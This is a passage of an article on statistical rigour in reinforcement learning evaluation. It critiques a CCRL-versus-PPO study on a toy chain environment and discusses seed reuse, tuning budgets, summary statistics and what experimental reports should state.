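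Deshmukh and colleagues also conclude that the advantage grows with the length of the chain. The gap in final return rises from 0.061 to 0.084, but the standard error of that increase is about 0.02. PPO's average time to reach 90% more than doubles, but a few failed runs could explain this. If runs that never reached 90% count as 200 updates, the averages and their standard errors are consistent with about 4, 6 and 12 of the 300 PPO runs failing on the three chains and the rest taking one or two updates. The increase would then come from eight additional failures, and typical runs would be about as fast on every chain.

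A claim that one CCRL agent can handle all three chains would need a different experiment. According to the paper, both algorithms need larger entropy coefficients on longer chains, so the settings probably have to change with chain length. The grid is the same for every chain, so the researchers could test this by averaging each setting's first-stage scores over the three lengths and picking the setting with the best average. For PPO, checking that setting would take only 900 new runs, compared with the 38,880 already used in the first stage.

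The hyperparameter searches were also unequal. Every run had the same number of episodes, but each CCRL search covered at least 2.7 times as many settings as a PPO search, and 5.3 times as many if the printed grid is right. CCRL also had a separate search for each k. Patterson and colleagues recommend, as a minimum, testing the same number of settings for every algorithm.

The results on familiar tasks are less favourable to CCRL. With k = 1 it roughly matched PPO on CartPole and Acrobot and did slightly worse on Mountain Car and Lunar Lander, and larger values of k didn't consistently help. Multiplying ratios also increases noise. In a CartPole test, the variance of the objective rose from about 10^4 with k = 1 to 10^10 with k = 3. The Risky Chain is a diagnostic task, built to expose a particular weakness. That is a legitimate use of a toy environment, but a win there is weak evidence of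 how CCRL would perform on tasks that don't expose that weakness.

### The best of twelve averages

In the second stage, Deshmukh and colleagues used the same 300 new seeds to choose among the 12 finalists and to report the winner's score. This is a small flaw, because the score still includes some of the luck that fresh runs should remove.

If 12 settings are equally good and their averages are independent and normally distributed, the highest average is expected to exceed the true value by 1.63 standard errors. The standard error is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation between runs and n is the number of runs per setting. The expected excess is therefore 1.63 × σ/√300 = 0.09σ with 300 runs per setting and 0.94σ with three. The table gives the excess for other searches, in units of σ.

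| Equally good settings | 3 runs each | 10 runs each | 30 runs each | 300 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 1.45 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| 1,296 | 1.92 | 1.05 | 0.61 | 0.19 |

Real settings differ in quality, which usually reduces the excess but rarely eliminates it. Patterson and colleagues simulated 1,000 tuning experiments with DQN on Mountain Car and found that about 96% of them overstated the average performance of the best setting.

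For PPO on the six-state chain, σ is about 0.27, so the excess is at most about 0.025 if the 12 finalists are roughly equal. That is small next to PPO's deficit of 0.084, and correcting for it would widen the gap. The excess matters more when comparing values of k, because those scores differ by only 0.01 to 0.04. A perfect score can also be partly luck. If each of the 12 finalists had a 1% chance of failing each run, there would be a 45% chance that at least one had no failures in 300 runs.

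A third set of seeds is necessary when the second set decided which setting to report and that choice may have inflated the winner's average enough to affect the claim. With three runs per finalist, it nearly always could have. If the researchers run only one setting on the second set, its average is a fair estimate, so a third set is unnecessary. For a PPO search of this kind, 300 more runs of the winner would add less than 2% to the total.

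### Good settings that the first stage misses

Rerunning the finalists on new seeds can't correct a poor choice of finalists, and ten seeds may have been too few to choose well on the Risky Chain. Deshmukh and colleagues report that nearly every run either solves the chain or collapses to leaving early. A setting that fails in 6% of runs has a 54% chance of showing no failures on ten seeds. Among settings with no failures, the ranking by average return depends on speed. The search could therefore have passed over a slower PPO setting that never fails and kept fast ones that sometimes collapse.

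PPO's grid may have left out the lower learning rates it needed. Its final score of 0.916 on the six-state chain corresponds to about 27 collapsed runs, but only about 12 runs seem never to have reached 90%. The other 15 apparently learned the task and then lost it, which often happens when updates are too large. The lowest policy learning rate in the grid was 0.01, while 0.0003 is a common default for larger networks. Such a small network may well need a higher rate than 0.0003, but the paper doesn't list the winning settings, so readers can't tell whether PPO's best value was at the edge of the grid.

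Patterson and colleagues propose a way to measure the uncertainty in the hyperparameter search. If each setting has ten runs, for example, the experimenter draws ten runs at random with replacement from each setting's results and records the highest average across settings. Repeating this many times gives a spread of results for the tuned algorithm without any new training. The method is useful, but it doesn't remove the upward bias, because each round still takes the highest of many noisy averages. If all the settings are equally good, the bias grows by a factor of about 1.4.

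### From seeds to robust averages

Concern about these problems became widespread in 2018, when Henderson, Islam and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. The paper showed that results depend strongly on network architecture, reward scaling and the choice of implementation. In one example, they trained the same agent ten times, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The two groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms.

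In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) addressed how to summarise a few runs on many tasks. They recommended confidence intervals instead of bare averages, and the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the scores and averages the rest. They computed the intervals with the bootstrap, which resamples the observed runs thousands of times to estimate how much the average varies.

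The interquartile mean works well across a collection of tasks such as the Atari games, where a few very easy or nearly impossible ones can dominate an ordinary average. It can be misleading for repeated runs on one task. On the Risky Chain, 6–9% of PPO's runs collapsed, and the interquartile mean would discard all of them because it drops the lowest quarter of runs. PPO's score would then be almost 1, the same as CCRL's, and the only difference between the methods in final performance would disappear. Patterson and colleagues make the same objection using DQN, which failed badly in a small share of runs on nearly every environment they tried.

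The subject has since reached textbooks. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, devotes the last of its seven parts to building and evaluating learning systems.

### A reporting list

The following list draws mainly on the advice of Patterson and colleagues. The last column applies it to the Risky Chain experiment.

| What to state | Why | Risky Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Search space | Shows whether the best value could lie outside it | Printed for both methods, though one total is wrong |
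| Tuning budget for each method | A larger search can produce a higher score by itself | Given, but unequal |
| Selection rule | Different rules pick different agents | Given for both stages |
| Chosen settings | Others can't run the agent without them | Missing |
| Seeds for choosing and for reporting | Reuse inflates the score | Given; the final choice and the report share 300 |
| Run length | Determines whether fast or lasting learning wins | 200 updates of 128 episodes |
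| Schedules in absolute steps | Percentages change meaning with run length | None listed |
| Spread of results | An average can hide failures | Standard errors, and a remark that runs split into two groups |
| Sensitivity curve | Shows how precise the tuning has to be | Missing |

Episodes are a poor measure of run length here too, because an agent that leaves the six-state chain immediately uses one step per episode, while one that completes it uses six.

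A report should state a schedule's first and last values and the absolute step at which the change ends. If it says only that "ε falls to 0.05 over the first tenth of training", the change takes 1,000 steps in a run of 10,000 and 100,000 steps in a run of a million, so someone who copies the schedule but trains for longer is running a different agent.

For the spread, Patterson and colleagues advise against standard errors, which are only confidence intervals with a low confidence level. They also separate uncertainty about the average from variation between runs, which papers often mix up. A confidence interval describes the first and shrinks as runs are added. A tolerance interval describes the second. It is a range that should contain a stated share of runs, such as 90%, and it stays wide if the runs differ widely. For PPO on the six-state chain, the average is known to within about 0.03,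 but a 90% tolerance interval would stretch from about 0.06 to 1.

A sensitivity curve is informative only if it includes the peak. In another experiment, Deshmukh and colleagues used a simplified model of sepsis treatment in which the agent has to build up a drug dose over several steps before treatment can work. They varied each method's limit on policy change. PPO's average survival over training rose from 0.652 to 0.732 as the limit fell from 0.5 to 0.05, and CCRL's rose from 0.681 to 0.815 as its limit fell from 5 to 1. Both were still rising at the smallest limit tested, so the curves may not include the peaks. The usual advice in this case is to extend the range, and CCRL's lead might grow or shrink at smaller limits.

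### When a paper leaves out 10,000 steps

Details missing from a report can change a result substantially. Patterson and colleagues tried to reproduce a 2018 comparison of SAC and DDPG on HalfCheetah. They followed the published description but used 30 runs instead of five, and SAC scored lower than the paper had reported.

They then found that examples in the public code began with 10,000 steps of purely random actions, which the paper hadn't mentioned. With this phase added, SAC's average closely matched the published one. The phase is a very simple exploration schedule, and it also improved DDPG.

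The published results also varied less between runs than the new ones. Patterson and colleagues came closest to matching this by keeping only the best five of their 30 seeds, which they call bad practice and did only to investigate the discrepancy. This doesn't prove that the original team selected seeds, since five unselected runs can also happen to be similar. Patterson and colleagues then gave DDPG settings already tuned for this kind of task. With those settings and no random phase, DDPG was competitive with SAC and probably better.

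Differences between software libraries can have the same effect. Castro points out that in Atari games with several lives, a library can end the episode either when the player loses one life or when the game is over. The choice can greatly affect scores. Two popular libraries end the episode at the first lost life by default and two others don't, so naming only "Atari" in a paper leaves the task partly undefined.

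### Castro's case against the single ranking

Even a complete report can rely too heavily on one number. Castro recommends analysing each game separately instead of ranking algorithms by their average over a benchmark. It is useful to know where a method helps, whether those games have something in common, and whether the gains persist when the hyperparameters change. An average shows none of this, and the order of two algorithms can depend on which games it includes.

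Castro also wants researchers to tune on one set of environments and compare algorithms only on another, ideally with no overlap. Atari researchers once did this more often, but many now tune and report on the same games. Like the randomly drawn environments that Whiteson and colleagues proposed, separate sets make it harder to overfit the settings. The scores will usually be lower, but they come closer to what a user with a new task can expect. A Risky Chain study could choose one setting on chains of four and five states and report its results on chains of six and seven.

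Analyzing each task separately makes false positives more likely. Someone who compares two identical algorithms on 57 games with a 5% error rate should expect about three apparent differences. Patterson and colleagues suggest making fewer comparisons or requiring stronger evidence for each one. Small samples are also a bigger problem for single tasks than for averages across tasks, as the error rates in the six-task benchmark showed.

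A summary number still has good uses. Anyone who has to choose one setting for many tasks needs some way to combine the scores, and an average is the simplest. A summary number can also show whether a code change has made an agent worse overall, or help a user who doesn't yet know which task the agent will face. It is most useful when it serves one of these purposes and the paper prints the individual results beside it. For PPO on the six-state chain, a plot of the 300 final returns would have shown two groups, one near 1 and one near 0.06, with almost nothing at the average of 0.916.
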